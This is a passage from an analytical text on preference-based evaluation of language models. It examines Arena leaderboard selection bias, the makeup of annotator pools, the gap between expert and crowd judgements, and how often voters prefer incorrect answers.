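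Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants makes a model look better than it is, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, it is about 20 points too high.

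An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. This is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

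Arena's better argument is that the benefit doesn't last. Once a model is public, new visitors vote on it, and their votes are independent of the developer's choice. Arena estimates that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and falls towards zero as more votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues had claimed a far larger gain from a simulation, but they give its result as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair, and neither figure is a good estimate of the gain on the real site.

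Fresh votes remove only part of the advantage. Variants usually differ in strength, and if their true strengths vary as much as the measurement error does, the highest-scoring of ten will appear about 22 points above the average. Around 11 of those points are a real difference, which will remain however many people vote. Arena considers this a good thing because it helps developers find their best model. But "best" here means the model that Arena's visitors like most, and a developer with only one entry can't select for their tastes.

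The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena said that anyone could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

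### Unequal access to data

Private testing also gives developers more of Arena's data, because a company that runs its own model receives every request sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a smaller company. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of these models.

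Arena also disputed the claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, saying the correct figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and separately counted models with publicly downloadable parameters but less open licences, which received another 29.7%. The two groups total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

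How much the extra data helps is less certain. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data had limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned to do well on Arena-style requests in particular.

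Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an LLM judge and no human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across models doesn't show that training one model to do better on ArenaHard will raise its Arena score by the same amount. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena's type of request, but it only weakly indicates how many places in the ranking a developer could gain.

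Developers also lose access to data when Arena retires their models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Of the models retired without notice, 64% were open. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's 27 variants came just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of those models, Llama 4 Maverick, appeared on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and it differed from the one people could download.

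After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to Arena as a separate entry and promised to change its policies.

The score was evidence about an experimental version that the public couldn't download, but readers had good reason to assume it described the downloadable one. Better statistics wouldn't have fixed this mismatch, which would exist even if every vote was sincere and the Bradley–Terry calculation was perfectly accurate.

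### What Arena changed

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena first proposed marking a score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the broader rule it introduced in September 2025, any model that Arena tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until it has enough fresh votes. If Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 old ones would halve the error from selection.

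The April 2026 policy also addresses the Maverick problem. A developer who wants a score for a model publicly available only on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena will remove it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

Arena has not adopted its critics' two strongest recommendations, which were to publish the score of every variant and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. Developers can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, and Arena still shares the results for unreleased models only with their developers. Readers can see from a new top-ranked model's label that its score is preliminary, but they can't tell whether the developer tested only that model or chose it as the best of thirty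 variants.

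## Who the annotators are

The annotator pool is the group of people who supply the judgements, such as visitors to the Arena site or people researchers hire for a paid study. A preference score depends on this group as well as on the models, so readers need to know who was in it.

### Four annotator pools

Crowdworkers sign up to a platform such as Prolific and do short paid tasks. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens paid 1,484 of them $12 an hour for four language tasks. In one task, people rated how offensive they found 50 Reddit comments, from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). They typically took 13 minutes, so each rating took about 16 seconds and earned them about five cents.

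Researchers choose experts for their knowledge and often give them more time. The Berkeley graduate students who rejudged Arena votes spent about four minutes on each comparison. At $12 an hour, four minutes costs 80 cents, about 15 times as much as one of the Reddit ratings. Two chatbot responses take longer to read than a Reddit comment, so the tasks aren't equivalent, but the cost of careful work helps explain why large datasets rely on quick judgements.

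Some benchmark makers rate responses themselves, as MT-Bench's did alongside outside experts. Makers know what each question is meant to test, but they may favour the answer they had in mind when they wrote the question.

Visitors to a public website are not paid, but they can use the models for free. They write their own requests, so they know what they wanted, but nobody checks that they understand the subject or have read both responses. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models.

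### Carelessness, knowledge and values

Annotators can disagree because one of them was careless, because one knows more than the other, or because they want different things from a response. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Careless errors are mostly random, so combining labels from several annotators reduces them. If three people each independently choose the right label 80% of the time, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in labels for German hate speech on TikTok. An expert who relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels had an average kappa of 0.65 with individual crowdworkers and 0.73 with their majority. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

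A majority vote doesn't help when most annotators lack the same knowledge. If only one person in five notices a false date in a well-written response, the majority will miss it however many people vote. In one of Pei and Jurgens's tasks, people read a passage and highlighted the answer to a question. This task had an answer key, so it can show differences in skill. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school. But when Pei and Jurgens checked by hand 50 answers that didn't fully match the key, they found eight where the crowdworkers were right and the key was wrong.

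When raters disagree because their values differ, there is no answer key to check them against. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked people to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager who is terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Ninety percent of the raters favored hiding the fear, but a rater who preferred honesty hasn't made a mistake. Keeping only the majority label removes that preference from the data as if it were an error.

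Researchers can often separate the causes of disagreement by changing the conditions and asking annotators again. Giving them more time should reduce careless errors, and giving them a reliable source should settle disagreements about facts. Any disagreement that remains is probably about values or an ambiguous request. The Berkeley students, who had time to check facts, still disagreed on some contests.

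### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

The best way to find out whether the pool matters is to compare how two pools judge the same responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) did this with MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, although MultiPref's makers had assumed that annotators within a group don't vary.

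Jha's main analysis keeps only the items on which both pools were unanimous, because two annotators who disagree have no majority. Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, comparing the benchmark's makers with the outside experts.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools compared | Experts and crowdworkers | Makers and outside experts |
| Items on which both pools were unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
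| Pools gave different verdicts | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The two annotator pools chose opposite winners on about 265 MultiPref items. On another 14.4% of items, one pool chose a winner and the other called a tie.

Including the other items requires a rule for split pools. Jha tried several and got reversal rates from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule. The lowest rate comes from counting every split as a tie, which leaves the same reversals, about 265, but divides them by all 10,461 items. The highest comes from a rule that favours the response labelled A whenever a pool is split, so it reflects the rule more than the annotators.

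The 9.2% also needs a baseline, because two pairs of people from a single pool would sometimes be unanimous in opposite directions. Suppose all four annotators come from the same population, and each independently chooses the more popular response 65% of the time, the other response 15% of the time, and a tie 20% of the time. Two of them will then disagree on 51.5% of items, close to the figure for MultiPref's experts. Among the items on which both pairs are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

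$$\frac{2 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.15^2}{(0.65^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.20^2)^2} \approx 8.1\%$$

and the pairs give different verdicts on 23.2%. These figures are very close to Jha's, although the example contains no difference between the pools at all.

Experts and crowdworkers may still judge differently. Real items vary, and if many have an obvious winner, chance will produce fewer reversals than in the example. But Jha's item-level results can't distinguish a difference in expertise from ordinary disagreement among individuals. One way to test this would be to randomly split the four annotators on each item into two pools and count how often the pools pick opposite winners.

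The win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point, given how often the pools disagreed and the roughly 3,500 comparisons per model. So some of the change is probably due to who the annotators were.

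### From a pool effect to a changed ranking

For two neighbouring models to swap places, the change of pool must help the lower one by more than the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of the difference between two models' changes at 2.6 points. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart. If pool effects follow a normal distribution, the probability that this pair swaps is

$$P(\text{swap}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8}{2.6}\right) \approx 1 - \Phi(0.31) \approx 38\%$$

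where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The pair kept its order, but that was partly luck.

When more models fall in the same range, the gaps between them are smaller. Jha imagines ten models evenly spaced over the 20 points between the best and worst of the six. Neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and any given pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is about 1 − 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or 87%. Jha's more exact figure is 86%, rising to 99.97% with twenty models.

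These figures are rough, and the match Jha cites to support them is a coincidence that doesn't confirm the method. The method gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, and resampling the real items also changed the ranking 28% of the time. But the real models aren't evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the method gives about 60%. It can't give less than 38%, the figure for the closest pair alone. The resampling also measures something else, because it starts from a set of pool effects that happened to leave the ranking unchanged.

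Jha is still right that a stable ranking of six models is little evidence of how stable a leaderboard of fifty would be. The swaps in rank would mostly be between models that are almost equally good.

Errors that cancel out in a ranking don't cancel out in uses that depend on individual labels, such as checking an LLM judge against human verdicts. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, and all agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts'. In the planned main analysis, which covered all items, the differences were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. The differences were 3.7 to 6.9 points on items where the judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first.

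In Chiang and colleagues' data, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with Arena's visitors on 75.6% of contests and with the Berkeley students on between 76.3% and 81.0%. Judges may therefore agree more with the crowd in some settings and more with experts in others, so a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans.

Jha's preprint is by one independent researcher, and each of its datasets covers only six models. Jha reports a smaller test that failed to find the judge effect and withdraws an explanation that later results contradicted, which is a good sign. The central claim about experts and crowds needs to be tested against the shuffled baseline and on more models.

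### The case for crowd votes

The comparison with the Berkeley students is Chiang and colleagues' main evidence that visitors' votes can be trusted. It used 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. GPT-4-Turbo's win rates were:

| Opponent | Visitors | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

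The visitors and both experts preferred the same model in each pairing. This supports using crowd votes to rank models, at least when one is clearly better. The visitors' margin was smaller, which is what random mistakes would produce. Against Llama-2-13B, their votes correspond to a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, compared with 330 to 370 for the experts. More votes would make the estimate of the smaller lead more precise but would not correct it.

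Agreement between visitors and experts on individual contests is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4-Turbo won most contests and two people could often agree by favouring it without looking at the particular responses. If the published win rates leave out ties, a visitor and the first expert would agree by chance on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of the Llama contests. They agreed on 72.8%. In the other three visitor-expert pairings, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points above chance.

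A single vote does not reliably predict an expert's choice, although thousands of votes can rank two unequal models correctly. The test included no closely matched models, whose order is the most uncertain at the top of a leaderboard.

### What demographics predict

Pei and Jurgens studied whether age, gender, race and education affect how people label text. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated the same Reddit comments 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly. In another task, people with college degrees rated the same work emails 0.15 points less polite than people who had only finished high school did.

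The differences are less certain than their published p-values imply. The statistical model accounts for differences in how offensive the comments are, but not in how strict the annotators are. Each person rated 50 comments, so a few unusually strict people in a small group could create an apparent difference between groups.

Pei and Jurgens also compared the ratings they collected with the comments' original scores in the Ruddit dataset. White annotators' average ratings correlated 0.66 with those scores, and Black and Asian annotators' ratings only about 0.4. They suggest that Ruddit may largely reflect what White annotators find offensive. But in a sample like this, a comment with nine ratings might have six from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Agreement between annotators was low, at 0.29 on a measure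 similar to kappa. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.29, an average of six has about 0.71, and a correlation of 0.66 for six raters would fall to 0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.71), or 0.42, for one. The difference in the number of raters could therefore explain the whole gap.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) extends this kind of research to conversations with chatbots. It links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to detailed participant profiles. The data cover 8,011 conversations with 21 models and include samples that match the census in the UK and the US. The paper uses three case studies to argue for more care in choosing whose feedback shapes a model. PRISM deliberately concentrates on controversial and value-laden subjects, where its makers expected people to disagree, so group differences there may be larger than for questions about spreadsheets. Participants also held their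 own conversations, so two groups' ratings can differ because they asked about different things.

Later work found that demographics do little to predict how a particular person will rate a text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five sets of ratings from 2,614 annotators, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. They trained a language model to predict how a given person would rate a text. One version received only the text. Another also received the person's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an identification number for the person, which let it learn that person's rating habits.

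Demographics improved the predictions a little for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but the identification number improved them much more. Demographics added almost nothing for new people. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the small gain came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use to identify them.

This is compatible with the differences in POPQUORN, because a real gap between group averages can still be a poor predictor of individual ratings. Suppose ratings in each group have a standard deviation of one point. With a gap of 0.29 points, a randomly chosen Black annotator would rate a comment higher than a randomly chosen White annotator about 58% of the time, so guessing from race alone which of them gave the higher rating would be only slightly more accurate than chance.

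The result is also limited because the model may have missed patterns that a larger dataset would reveal, and because the annotators rated short texts for qualities such as intimacy and sentiment rather than choosing between chatbot responses.

Taubenfeld and colleagues collected more than 23,000 choices on everyday dilemmas from 550 people and found only small differences between groups. The share who chose the more empathetic action was 42% each for raters from England, the US and elsewhere, 41% for women and 43% for men. The largest gap on empathy was by age, with 47% for people aged 18 to 34 and 41% or 42% for older groups.

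These averages over many dilemmas can hide disagreement. If one group chose empathy in every family dilemma and in no work dilemma, and another did the reverse, both could average 50% while disagreeing on every one. Most raters also came from the US and the UK, so the results are weak evidence about people elsewhere.

### Voters in France and on Scale's platform

The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, where visitors compare two anonymous models as they do on Arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had received more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of its data is in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in one large public dataset from Arena's founders. Education and science make up 32% of the topics, perhaps because many schools and universities use the site.

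Termignon and colleagues argue that the votes reflect spontaneous public interest because nobody pays the visitors. That is doubtful for pupils who vote because a teacher set the exercise. In some workshops, participants discuss the responses as a group, so their votes may not be independent. The mix of voters could also change quickly. The site had about 300,000 visitors in its first 16 months, and a national digital skills programme expects to bring more than 1.5 million students to it in 2026. A model could then move up or down the ranking because the voters have changed. Termignon and colleagues call the ranking indicative and mainly educational.

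Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers, recruits a different group. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that lets verified users try many models and occasionally asks them to compare the one they are using with another. About 32% of the users are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe, and their median age is 31. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate the results.

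Scale AI says 88.6% of these users have a college degree, but its "college" category includes current students. It also says more than half have an advanced or professional degree, although it counts anyone with a bachelor's degree and a professional job as "professional". The users are clearly well educated, but perhaps less so than these figures suggest.

Like Arena's visitors, they tend to choose long and heavily formatted responses. A response 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time. With those controls it ranked fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat ranked first. The two groups were recruited differently, which suggests that the preference isn't limited to Arena's hobbyists.

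Scale AI has a commercial interest in this ranking. It promises not to give outsiders the preference data behind the scores, and to wait 60 days before giving them similar data. Developers who want to rank well would have a reason to buy the similar data. The delay limits the buyers' advantage but doesn't remove it, since users' tastes probably change little in two months.

Neither site's results are enough to show that its users have different preferences from Arena's. The sites also differ from Arena in their requests, languages, models and interfaces, any of which could change a ranking. To isolate the effect of the voters, people from each site would need to judge the same set of responses.

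### Individual labels, reported pools and separate rankings

The easiest remedy is to publish every annotator's label with an anonymous identifier. If a dataset contains only majority labels, researchers can't tell whether a 60% preference came from uncertainty within every group or from two groups with opposite tastes. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, another public dataset, because it contains only combined scores without annotator identities. PRISM includes the identities, but only one person rated each conversation. Researchers therefore need several people to judge at least some of the same items, and a record of who those people were.

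Benchmark makers can also report how they recruited annotators, what they paid them and asked them to do, how long the work took, and what the annotators knew about the subject. Reporting this takes almost no extra work and lets readers judge whether the annotators resemble the people they are interested in, but it doesn't correct the score for any mismatch.

Ranking models separately for each group goes further, but it needs many more votes. African users make up 8.6% of Scale AI's total. If they vote as often as everyone else, a ranking based only on their votes would have margins of error about 3.4 times as wide (1/√0.086). GPT-5 Chat's margin would grow from about ±8 points to about ±28. The top seven models are within 53 points of one another, so the ranking would be too uncertain to order most of them.

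One solution is partial pooling, in which a group's estimate starts near the overall average and moves away from it as evidence from that group accumulates. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, calls this the most successful approach so far. Partial pooling helps with annotators who are new or have labelled only a few items. The survey also covers methods that predict the full spread of labels, so that a dilemma on which people split evenly doesn't end up with a single "correct" answer.

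Demographic groups predict individual judgements poorly, so they may be the wrong way to group annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how often they agree with one another. For preference votes, this could separate people who want a short answer from those who want an explanation, whatever their age or nationality. But people can also agree because they share a mistake, so before concluding that a cluster's members share values, researchers should check whether they still agree after seeing the facts.

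## Whether preferred answers are correct

A visitor who compares two responses can see at a glance which one is longer, better organised or more confidently worded. To find out which one is correct, the visitor has to look up each factual claim or redo each calculation. The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena votes took the time to do this, but an unpaid visitor has little reason to.

The errors can also be hard to notice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations with language models. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Knowing the subject helped one user, an expert on Italian comics, who kept testing the model until it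 made something up.

Suppose that exactly one of two responses is correct. A voter notices the error in the other with probability *d* and then picks the correct one. A voter who doesn't notice goes by appearance, and picks the correct one with probability *s*. The correct response then wins with probability

$$P = d + (1 - d)\,s$$

If voters notice half of the errors and otherwise choose at random, the correct response wins 75% of the time. If they notice only one error in five, and otherwise choose the correct response just 30% of the time because the wrong one looks better (*s* = 0.3), the correct response wins 44% of the time.

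Voters can favor a response for its citations without checking whether the cited pages support it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. Responses with more supporting citations tended to win more votes, with a coefficient of 0.29 in a Bradley–Terry model. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient, 0.27. Voters can see how many citations a response has without opening the pages they would need to read to check them.

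### Confident text and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident writing hides errors. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Separate groups were needed because looking for errors changed how people rated the response overall.

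Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered them much less. Raters may not care much about facts, or the people marking errors may have missed many of them, which would make factual errors look less important to the ratings than they were.

A further experiment shows that the crowdworkers missed many factual errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. The crowdworkers saw the responses but not the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues acted as the experts and checked about 60 responses in each style. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

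| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about 57% of the faulty responses in the cautious style, 21% in the ordinary style and 9% in the assertive style.

The experts' figures may be biased, because Hosking and colleagues knew what they expected to find and could see the tone of each response as they marked it. The experts also marked few responses per style, so 12.5% is about six faulty responses and 24.6% is about 14. That difference is too small to establish that assertive responses contain more errors. But the crowd's figures fell by more than two-thirds between the cautious and assertive styles. Accuracy could explain this only if the assertive responses had far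 fewer errors, and the experts found no sign of that.

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but little time to do so. They earned 60p per pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for a list of possible errors. They still agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa), perhaps because many of them skipped the same checks.

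A poor first impression can also lead annotators to see errors that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written for a different request. The annotators marked these responses as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false and the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

A third group rated how assertive the responses were, and these ratings correlated with overall quality at 0.68. People may like assertive writing, or good responses may tend to sound confident. The hidden instructions provide better evidence that tone matters, because the cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated responses. But that instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so tone may not account for the whole drop in ratings.

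### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided unknown error rates by putting known errors into the answers. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some versions were correct, and others had factual or language mistakes. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

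Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowdworkers for 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts judged 200 of those comparisons. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which every version started at 1,000.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

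If a tie counts as half a win, a long correct answer would score about 59% against a long one with major errors when crowdworkers judge, and 83% when experts do. Crowdworkers also rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. That ranking requires a preference for length, because random carelessness would push all the ratings closer together without putting a wrong answer ahead of a correct one.

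Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, which should help if people notice the errors but give them little weight. It hardly helped the crowdworkers, who rated the short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and the short answers with major errors at 955. So the main problem was that they didn't notice the errors, or didn't look for them.

The experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries and took about two minutes per comparison. They weren't specialists in stress or any other topic in the questions, and doubting Floga takes no special training, so their advantage probably came from reading more carefully. The crowdworkers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, which is too short for most people to read two 100-word answers.

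### Mathematics votes on Arena

Visitors to Arena may be more careful than paid crowdworkers because they ask their own questions. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025 and found 2,773 mathematics requests with a definite answer. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark both responses to each request as correct or incorrect, and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which these two models agreed.

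| Correct responses | Comparisons | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23%, about 490 | Chose the correct one 74% of the time, about 365 votes |
| Both | 67%, about 1,440 | Chose a winner 56% of the time, about 800 votes |
| Neither | The remaining 10%, about 210 | Not reported |

About 800 votes therefore chose between two correct answers, while at most 490 could have favored the only correct answer. Even in mathematics, where correctness is unusually clear, most of the votes that picked a winner must have depended on something other than correctness.

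The 74% is harder to interpret, because Jung and colleagues don't say how they counted ties. Ties and "both are bad" make up 27.5% of the whole dataset. If the 74% is a share of only the votes that picked a winner, voters preferred the wrong answer in the other 26% of cases. If it is a share of all votes, some of the other 26% preferred neither answer. The second reading seems more likely, since the 56% for two correct answers must include ties. If 10% of all votes were ties, for example, 16% went to the wrong answer, and the correct one won 82% of the votes that picked a winner. Jung and colleagues found voters choosing wrong answers, especially on precise calculations involving discounts, taxes or square roots.

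If the 74% excludes ties, and voters who missed an error chose at random, the formula above implies that voters overall noticed about 48% of the errors. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did worse with ordinary text, but the two tasks are very different. A person can check a sum by redoing it, and many visitors may have already known the answers to their questions.

Language models made the correctness labels, so some will be wrong. Requiring two models to agree removes many of these mistakes, but not those that both models make. This requirement also removed 630 requests, or 23%. If those were mostly hard problems, voters probably did worse on them, and the 74% figure would be too high for Arena's mathematics requests in general.

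Jung and colleagues also looked at what winning responses had in common when both responses in a pair were correct. GPT-5.2 tagged 50% of the winners as concise and 48% as elaborate, which suggests that visitors want different things. These shares are hard to interpret without the same figures for the losing responses.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares winning and losing answers across general Arena votes, with positive scores for traits that voters rewarded. Factual correctness scored 0.11, but structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) were more strongly associated with winning. Confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

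### The mix of requests

Correctness also affects the overall ranking less when few requests depend on it. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of requests concerned programming and software development, which probably reflects who uses the site. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner in 79% of those. Another 205 asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", a question people use to expose models' mistakes.

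The ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain these wins, and its explanations consistently cited correctness and precision. These explanations are only suggestive, because a language model will produce a reason for any win it is asked to explain. But the change in rank is real, and a buyer who needs tables processed correctly would not see it in the overall ranking.

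### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation, gives a much harsher estimate. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI* (2025), it says that it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It also says that visitors skim for two seconds before they vote, but it gives no evidence for that figure.

In one of its two examples, a visitor preferred a response claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. But the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117. In the other example, the preferred response misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

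Two bad votes and a 52% disagreement rate aren't enough to establish how common bad votes are. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If every vote had picked a winner, reviewers choosing at random would have disagreed with about 50% of the votes, and allowing ties makes disagreement more likely. MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other on about half of the items, but that doesn't show that half of their labels were wrong.

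Other checks found more agreement. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts review 100 votes on web search models, and the experts agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, excluding ties. The Berkeley students also agreed with Arena's visitors on most contests. Both teams were closely connected to Arena and so had an interest in finding agreement, but they described their methods. Surge AI has the opposite interest, because developers who distrust free votes may pay for annotation. Plushcap, which indexes company blogs, lists another Surge AI post on how Anthropic uses Surge AI's services to train and evaluate Claude. Surge AI's 52% figure is best treated as a company's claim about its competition until someone publishes the votes and the reviews.

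### Preference as a measure in its own right

Defenders of preference scores can reply that the scores were never meant to measure only correctness. Miroyan and colleagues say they don't treat the winning response as objectively correct. They argue that only the person who wrote a request knows what it was for, which makes that person a better judge of the response than an outside expert.

Many requests also have no single correct answer. Even on a site for models with web search, Miroyan and colleagues classed only 19.3% of requests as looking up a fact. The rest asked for things such as recommendations, explanations or creative writing. A test of correctness leaves out most of what makes responses to these requests good or bad. Wu and Aji describe an accurate explanation of black holes that is too complicated for the eight-year-old who asked. They also point out that a draft email containing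 a wrong detail can still be useful.

In the 800 votes between two correct mathematics answers, an answer key would score both answers the same, but someone learning algebra has good reason to prefer the one that shows each step. Those votes are misleading only if someone presents them as evidence of mathematical ability. Some are probably close to random, like many of the choices between greetings, but random votes don't consistently favour any model.

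The defence succeeds completely for the claim that a site's visitors prefer one model's responses to another's, provided that the votes are honest and numerous enough. It also works well for tone and taste, where nobody is a better judge than the person asking. It works somewhat less well for clarity, because readers know whether an explanation was easy to follow but may not know that it was easy because it left out the difficult part.

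Usefulness is harder to judge from a vote, because people usually vote before using the response. The software engineer Sean Goedecke distinguishes comparing responses from using them to get work done. People comparing two pieces of code may be swayed by which one looks better, but they would find out whether the code works if they were debugging a program. This difference matters on a site where 30% of requests concern programming.

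French votes offer some support for this distinction. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA. When visitors voted after a single request, a typical difference in the use of bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% after longer conversations. People may pay less attention to formatting once they have worked with a model for a while. But visitors chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different needs from the start.

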